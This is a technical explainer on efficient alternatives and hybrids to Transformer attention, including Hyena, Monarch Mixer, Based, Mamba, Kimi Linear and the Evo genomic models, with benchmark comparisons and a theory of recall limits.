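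Hyena, which uses no attention, roughly matched Transformers on the Pile. After training on 15 billion tokens, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters had a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a Transformer of the same size. Its training took 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 18 percent fewer than the Transformer's 4.77 × 10¹⁹. In the smaller pair of models, Hyena had a slightly lower perplexity, 11.1 against 11.2, but used almost the same amount of computation.

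FFTs run inefficiently on GPUs, so Hyena saved time only on long sequences. In timings of single layers, it was 100 times faster than FlashAttention at 64,000 tokens and twice as fast at about 8,000, but it was no faster on sequences shorter than a threshold somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000. The Pile models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so the 18 percent saving would not have shortened their training on the hardware of the time.

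The largest Hyena language model, a preliminary run with 1.3 billion parameters, was not compared with a Transformer. The longest run trained a 153-million-parameter model on 137 billion tokens. With three worked examples in the prompt, this model averaged 49.3 percent on SuperGLUE, about the same as the 49.1 percent of a small GPT-Neo trained on more than twice as much text. Without examples, it scored slightly lower than GPT-Neo, at 41.5 percent to 43.8. For sequences of up to 8,000 tokens, the paper recommends adding attention if quality is all that matters.

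### Generating text with Hyena

Unlike H3, Hyena has no built-in recurrent form, because its kernels come from a network instead of a state equation. To produce a new token, it applies each kernel to all the earlier inputs, so it must store them, much as a Transformer stores keys and values.

*Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023) addresses this problem by fitting a compact SSM to each kernel after training. The model can then generate text in constant memory, and the paper reports no loss of quality. In *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, a blog post on the same research, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues note that Hyena's kernels need a larger state than H3's. Hyena's freer kernels therefore require more memory, but only when the model generates text.

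Together AI built StripedHyena, a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters that combines attention with Hyena layers. Together AI's *Paving the way to efficient architectures* (2023) reports that in its scaling experiments, models that mixed several kinds of layer always beat uniform ones for the same amount of computation. StripedHyena averaged 27.5 on three long-document tasks, against 24.2 for Mistral 7B, a leading open Transformer of the time. The lead came almost entirely from summarising government reports, and Mistral did better on questions about scientific papers. StripedHyena's cache was less than half the size of a comparable Transformer's, even one that shared keys and values to save memory.

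### Monarch Mixer: cutting the cost of width

In a Transformer, the compute for attention grows quadratically with sequence length. The layers that process each token separately also scale quadratically, but with the width of the token's vector. They multiply the vector by large matrices, so doubling its width quadruples the compute. H3 and Hyena did not change these layers. *Monarch Mixer* (Fu, Arora and colleagues, 2023) used one kind of matrix to reduce the compute for both parts.

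An ordinary matrix that turns 16 numbers into 16 others has 256 entries. A Monarch matrix does the job in two rounds. It arranges the numbers in a 4 × 4 grid, multiplies each row by its own 4 × 4 matrix, swaps rows and columns, and multiplies each row again. After the second round, every output can depend on every input, but the process takes only 128 multiplications. In matrix notation,

M = P L P R P

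where P rearranges the numbers, and L and R are block-diagonal, with small square blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For N numbers the cost is about 2N^1.5 instead of N². At N = 65,536, that is 128 times less.

Monarch matrices can represent the Fourier transform, though not every matrix, so a model can use them to compute convolutions. They need more operations than an FFT but run more efficiently on GPUs. At 64,000 inputs on a consumer GPU, a Monarch convolution reached 41 percent of the chip's top speed, compared with 3 percent for an FFT.

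The speedup depends heavily on input size. On an A100, a Monarch convolution was about 21 times faster than an ordinary matrix multiplication at 64,000 inputs but only 1.2 times faster at 4,000. Sequences can easily reach the larger size, but the vectors inside the group's language models had at most a few thousand numbers.

The main test was M2-BERT, a version of Google's BERT. BERT reads a whole passage at once, and developers use it for tasks such as classification and search rather than for generating text. M2-BERT replaces attention with gated convolutions. In the other layers, it replaces the large matrices with matrices of four blocks, not the full Monarch construction. The four-block matrices need a quarter of the computation, but because the number of blocks is fixed, the computation still grows with the square of the width.

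It matched BERT on GLUE, another set of language-understanding tasks, with about a quarter fewer parameters:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 | 79.6 |
| M2-BERT-base | 80 | 79.9 |
| M2-BERT-base, full size | 110 | 80.9 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 82.1 |
| M2-BERT-large | 260 | 82.2 |
| M2-BERT-large, full size | 341 | 82.8 |

At 4,096 tokens, the smallest M2-BERT processed text 9.1 times faster than a standard version of BERT-base. Compared with BERT using FlashAttention, it was only 5 percent faster at 512 tokens, about twice as fast at 4,096 and 3.1 times as fast at 8,192.

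When a model generates text, an output must not depend on later tokens, but a Monarch matrix mixes all positions. Blocking these connections one by one would make the computation quadratic in sequence length again. Fu and colleagues instead treated the sequence as a polynomial, as S4's convolution method does. Multiplying z^j by z^k gives z^(j+k), so information can only move to the same or a later position. They worked out which Monarch matrices keep this property, and padded the input with zeros so that nothing wraps round from the end to the beginning.

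The resulting model, M2-GPT, has neither attention nor the usual layers that process each token separately. A version with 360 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens of the Pile, had a perplexity of 9.0, slightly better than the Transformer (9.1) and Hyena (9.2). The group had not optimised it for generating text, and tested it only at small sizes.

### From language to genomes

Hyena's most ambitious uses have been in genomics. Changing one letter of DNA can alter a protein, and some interactions span more than 100,000 letters, so a model benefits from reading long sequences at single-letter resolution. Earlier Transformers for DNA read at most about 4,000 tokens at a time, and many grouped several letters into each token.

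In *HyenaDNA*, Nguyen, Poli and colleagues (2023) trained small Hyena models on one human reference genome, letter by letter, with contexts of up to a million letters. At that length, a two-layer version trained 160 times faster than a Transformer with FlashAttention. Training directly on such long sequences was unstable, so they began with 64 letters and doubled the length in stages. For sequences of 450,000 letters, this cut training time by 40 percent and raised accuracy on a later test by 7.5 points.

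HyenaDNA set new records on 12 of 18 datasets from an earlier project, using 1.6 million parameters where that project had used 2.5 billion. But the sequences in these tests were shorter than 5,000 letters, so the results are better evidence for reading DNA one letter at a time than for long context. A task that required the model to identify the species from a stretch of DNA gave better evidence for long context. Nguyen and colleagues report that the model effectively solved it once the context reached a million letters. Longer contexts also improved predictions of the next letter, except in models with too few layers to use them.

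Its successor, Evo, is a StripedHyena model with 7 billion parameters and a context of 131,072 letters. According to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*, Hyena layers do most of the processing, and attention layers help store and combine information. Evo was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* lists the sources as some 80,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea and more than two million sequences from plasmids and from viruses that infect microbes.

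Evo 2 extends this to all domains of life, including plants and animals. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues including Poli and Ré, describes versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters. The larger one was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Training for both began with contexts of 8,192 letters and increased them to a million. In a test with random DNA, Evo 2 could retrieve a 100-letter sequence from anywhere in a million letters.

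Evo 2 also uses attention. Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, combines attention with short, medium and long convolutions. At 40 billion parameters, it trained up to three times faster than an optimised Transformer on sequences of a million letters, and up to 1.3 times faster on sequences of 16,000. HyenaDNA's speedup was much larger, at 160 times, but it came from a tiny model with no attention.

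For safety, the developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants, from the training data for both Evo models. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly, and that its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked in experiments. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governance, argues more broadly that a model's abilities depend on its data, so outsiders may struggle to judge models trained on data they cannot inspect. The omission makes misuse of Evo 2 harder but does not rule it out, because the model is fully open and anyone with enough computing power and expertise could train it further on viral genomes.

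## Based and Mamba: what a fixed-size memory can recall

H3 and Hyena came within a few tenths of a point of Transformers in perplexity. In 2023, Ré's students found that most of the remaining gap came from the models' difficulty recalling earlier text. The group developed Based in response. Gu and Dao, who had by then moved to other universities, developed Mamba.

### Where the gap comes from

In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on text from the Pile. They compared attention with H3, Hyena, RWKV (a recurrent model from outside the group) and a long convolution without gates. Their Transformer used the newer Llama design. At about 360 million parameters, Hyena trailed it by 0.6 points, whereas the Hyena paper had reported a gap of 0.1.

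They then picked out the tokens that seemed to require recall. A token counted if it completed a pair that had already appeared in the same passage and was rare in the training data. In a passage about the lyricist Tim Rice, for example, "Rice" counts the second time it follows "Tim". These tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for an average of 82 percent of the gap.

| Model (about 360 million parameters) | Perplexity, all tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
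|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Long convolution, no gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

Recall explained about 40 percent of the gap for the convolution without gates, which did worse on everything, and all of the gap for RWKV. The method is crude because it catches only exact repeats, but the effect is large. A Transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times its size had 3.43.

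This was surprising because H3 and Hyena had been designed to pass tests of associative recall. Each string in those tests had only one question, always at the end, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and Eyuboglu's team wrote a harder version, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", for example, the model must give the values for A, C, F, E and B in turn. Two-layer Transformers solved MQAR with vectors of 64 numbers, whether the strings had 64 tokens or 512. Gated convolutions scored above 90 percent only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the string had tokens.

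The cause is the fixed kernel, which weights earlier tokens only by their distance. Each feature has its own kernel, so a model can cover several distances, but it needs more features to cover more distances.

Adding a small amount of attention fixed most of the problem. When the researchers added three attention layers to a simple gated-convolution model and applied them only at tokens that had occurred before, perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the Transformer's 9.44. Attention at randomly chosen tokens made the model worse. With unrestricted attention in the same three layers, the model reached a perplexity of 8.59, better than the Transformer's, with 18 percent less computation. This helps explain why the H3 hybrid, which had two attention layers, did so well.

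### Why a fixed state limits recall

Suppose a model reads a list of 1,000 keys, each with a value chosen at random from a vocabulary of 1,024. Each value takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the 1,000 values take 10,000 bits. If the model's state has only 5,000 bits, many different lists must leave it in the same state. However well it was trained, the model will then give the same answers for all of those lists, and the answers can be completely right for only one of them.

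In the Based paper, Arora and colleagues prove that any recurrent model that solves MQAR needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Arora (2024) explains the proof with an analogy in *Understanding and building efficient machine learning architectures*. Alice has a string of n bits and sends Bob a single message, which he must use to name the bit at a position Alice did not know in advance. The message, which corresponds to the model's state, needs on the order of n bits.

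Attention meets this requirement because its key-value cache grows with the input. A fixed state can still be large enough in practice. A state of one million 16-bit numbers holds 16 million bits, 1,600 times what the list needs, and ordinary text is much more predictable than a random list. The theorem therefore doesn't explain all the failures of small models on short strings. Some designs also use their state badly, and H3 and Hyena recalled less than Mamba with states of equal size.

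The order of the input matters too. If the question "When did Galileo move to Florence?" comes before a biography, a recurrent model only has to keep the date. If the question comes afterwards, the model must already have stored the date, along with every other fact someone might ask about. A Transformer can look back at the earlier text in either case.

### Based: linear attention and a short window

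Based builds on linear attention, which other researchers proposed in 2020. Ordinary attention weights each value by exp(q·k), so it must compare each query with every stored key. Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns a vector into a list of features. The model can then keep two running totals instead of all the keys and values:

S(i) = S(i−1) + φ(k(i)) v(i)ᵀ

z(i) = z(i−1) + φ(k(i))

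output(i) = φ(q(i))ᵀ S(i) / φ(q(i))ᵀ z(i)

Neither total takes up more memory as the text gets longer, but keys can interfere with one another. In a simplified example with two features, single-number values and no division, key a has features (1, 0) and value 2, and key b has features (0, 1) and value 4. S is then (2, 4), and a query for a correctly returns 2. With only two features, a third key has to overlap with the others. If its features are (0.6, 0.8) and its value is 10, S becomes (8, 12), and the query for a now returns 8. Adding features keeps more keys apart but makes the state larger.

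Based chooses its features so that the product approximates attention's exponential by the first terms of its Taylor series:

exp(x) ≈ 1 + x + x²/2

The group shortened the keys to 16 numbers, which gives 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 features. With values of 64 numbers, S would hold about 17,500 numbers. Ordinary attention with 64-number keys and values stores the same amount for about 137 tokens.

The approximation is close for small scores but not for large ones. At x = 1 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.7, and at x = 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148. Linear attention therefore can't focus on one matching token as sharply as ordinary attention does. Based adds layers with exact attention over the last 64 or 128 tokens. Linear attention and this windowed attention each make up about a fifth of the layers, and the rest are gated convolutions.

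The researchers trained six kinds of model on MQAR, varying the size of the state to measure the trade-off between memory and recall. Within each kind, a larger state almost always improved recall, and Based recalled more than Mamba for the same state size. A larger state also slows generation, because the chip has to move more data for every new token.

The table compares models with about 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same 50 billion tokens. SWDE tests whether a model can extract facts from web pages, FDA tests whether it can extract them from regulatory documents, and SQuAD tests whether it can answer questions about a passage.

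| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.28 | 6.30 | 6.28 |
| SWDE (%) | 76.5 | 64.5 | 52.8 |
| FDA (%) | 80.5 | 30.4 | 18.5 |
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 43.5 | 41.6 | 35.9 |
| Common-sense tests (%) | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

The three models predict text equally well, yet the Transformer's FDA score is more than four times Mamba's. Based beats Mamba by about 10 points on average across the three recall tests but trails the Transformer by 21 points. Based was 24 times as fast as the Transformer in a test in which one GPU generated 128 texts at once. For models with 360 million parameters, it was only twice as fast.

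In her March 2025 retrospective, Arora writes that Based "quietly reshaped the landscape of efficient architectures". She lists Mamba-2, later versions of RWKV and MiniMax among the models that adopted its design, which combines large-state linear attention with a local operation. Based's direct influence is hard to establish, since linear attention was already well known and the first Mamba paper describes it as a simple kind of state-space model. MQAR's influence is easier to see, because other research teams now use the test to compare designs.

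Arora also describes converting an existing Transformer into such a model, which takes less compute than training one from scratch because somebody else has already trained the Transformer. The group converted Llama 405B using 16 GPUs for two days, while Meta had used 16,000 GPUs for at least 54 days to train the original.

### Mamba: choosing what to keep

Albert Gu and Tri Dao, both former doctoral students of Ré's, published *Mamba* in December 2023 without him as a co-author. By then Gu was at Carnegie Mellon and Dao at Princeton. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) builds directly on the work of Ré's group, starting from S4's equations and merging H3's layer with the part of a Transformer that processes each token separately.

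S4 uses the same Δ, B and C at every step, while Mamba computes them from the current token. B then controls what enters the state, C controls what the layer reads from it, and Δ controls how far the state moves towards the new input. Gu and Dao call this selectivity. With a state of one number, the update can take the form

x(k) = (1 − g(k)) x(k−1) + g(k) u(k)

where the model computes g(k), a number between 0 and 1, from the input u(k). Suppose the inputs are 5, 9 and 7, and only the 5 matters. The model can set g to 1, 0 and 0, and the state stays at 5. An S4 layer with Ā = 0.5 and B̄ = 1 has to treat all three inputs alike, so its state goes from 5 to 11.5 to 12.75.

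Selectivity rules out S4's fast convolution. In Mamba, the weight of an earlier input depends on every gate since then, so no single kernel fits all positions. Gu and Dao use a parallel scan instead. Each step multiplies the state by some number a and adds some number b. Two steps in a row amount to one step of the same form:

a₂(a₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)x + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A GPU can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. For 16,384 steps this takes 14 rounds, plus about as many more to fill in the states in between. As in FlashAttention, the program keeps intermediate results in the chip's fast memory and recomputes them when needed for training. The total work is proportional to the length of the text.

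Gu and Dao tested selectivity by having models copy certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A model with S4 layers scored 18.3 percent, and replacing them with selective layers raised this to 97.0 percent. H3 scored 57.0 percent and Hyena 30.1 percent, so gates around a fixed kernel were not enough to solve the task. Mamba also passed the induction head test on strings of a million tokens after training on strings of 256. That test requires a model to remember only one token, so it is weak evidence about how much Mamba can remember.

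The main language result in 2023 was that a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3 percent on six common-sense and language tests. Pythia, a family of open Transformers trained on the same data, scored 59.1 at that size and 61.7 at 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. However, it only did about as well as a stronger Transformer design than Pythia when the two were compared at up to 1.3 billion parameters. The six tests used short inputs, so they did not show the weakness in recall that Arora's team later measured.

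Mamba-2 followed in 2024. *Mamba-3* (2026) brings back complex-valued states, which S4 used and the first Mamba dropped for text. It also reports better results for the model alone and for hybrids with attention.

### Hybrids at large scale

Large models use fixed-state layers mainly in combination with attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. On every task compared, it beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. Its key-value cache was up to 75 percent smaller, and it generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

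Its fixed-state layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention that can replace stored values. If plain linear attention stores 2 under key a and later stores 5 under the same key, a query for a returns 7. KDA reads out the 2 and adds only the difference, 3, so the query returns 5. KDA also makes old information decay at a separate rate for each row of the state, while its direct predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, uses one rate for a whole attention head. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA improved mathematics scores by two to six points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

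Researchers outside Ré's group designed both layers. They are closer to linear attention and Mamba-2 than to the long convolutions of H3 and Hyena.

Kimi Linear keeps full attention in 7 of its 27 layers. The other layers, about three-quarters of the total, need no cache, which explains the 75 percent saving. The remaining cache still grows with every token, so the saving is a constant factor, as the group had said of FlashAttention's speed-up.

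Several of the largest open models now use a similar mixture. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. Raschka describes it in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. *FrontierReplay* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and *DASC* (2026) lists the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 as another hybrid. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, also a new open model, combines local and global attention instead.

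*Kimi K3* (2026) ranks K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it compares. It reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K3's predecessor, but that figure includes gains from better training and data as well as the new architecture. K3 is good evidence that a hybrid can compete near the frontier, but it doesn't show how much the KDA layers contribute.

### What the attention layers still do

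Hybrids make it harder for the companies that run them to reuse earlier computation. Many requests begin with the same text, such as long instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. A Transformer can reuse the stored keys and values up to any token. A fixed-state layer overwrites its state as it processes new tokens, so it can resume only from a point where the system saved a copy. Reuse matters commercially. Kimi (2026) charges $3.00 per million tokens of new input to K3 but $0.30 for reused input, and reports a reuse rate above 90 percent in coding work.

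In hybrid models, *Tail-Replay* (2026) saves only the attention layers' cache and rebuilds the other layers' states by running them over a short, recent stretch of the text. This approximation works because the contributions of older tokens fade. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) takes a similar approach. If a recent stretch is enough to rebuild the state, the fixed-state layers probably hold little information about distant text, and the attention layers do most of the long-range recall. However, *DASC* found that some parts of the state last much longer than others.

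Removing attention completely still weakens recall. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted a Transformer with a billion parameters into a Mamba-like model without attention. They first trained a linear-attention model to imitate the Transformer, then used it to train the Mamba version. The final model's perplexity was 14.01, close to the Transformer's 13.86, but it still did worse on tasks that depend on recalling the input. Arora's team found the same pattern in 2023.

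*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) predicts that frontier models will keep access to the whole text in a minority of their layers. Kimi K3, announced two days after the paper's first version, has such access in about 26 percent of its layers. A leading model with only fixed-state layers would count against the prediction.

### Tracking changes

Fixed-state models may have an advantage when information keeps changing. Suppose a magician hides a ball under one of five cups and repeatedly swaps the cups. To find the ball, a model has to follow every swap in order. A recurrent layer can update its state after each swap, but theory predicts that Transformers will fail once the sequence of swaps is long enough.

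*StateBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, tests this at four levels of difficulty. The easiest requires a model to find a value that never changes, and the hardest resembles the cups. When Ai2 trained models directly on the tasks, recurrent and hybrid models handled much longer inputs than Transformers did. But nearly all the open models it tested without this training, including hybrids, did no better than chance at the hardest level. Ordinary training doesn't seem to teach the skill, even to models that could learn it.

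The design of the state also matters. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds an extra term to Mamba-3's update, which improves its performance on a similar shell game without enlarging the state.

### Competition from sparse attention

Newer forms of attention also need less computation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but replaces full attention in the other 24 with sparse attention. According to Raschka, a learned component in these 24 layers selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, which is about 0.2 percent of the positions in a million-token text.

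The model can select different positions for each new token, so it doesn't have to fix the selection in advance. In the Galileo example, it could still look up the date after reading the question. But the earlier text has to stay in memory, so sparse attention reduces computation while the cache still grows.
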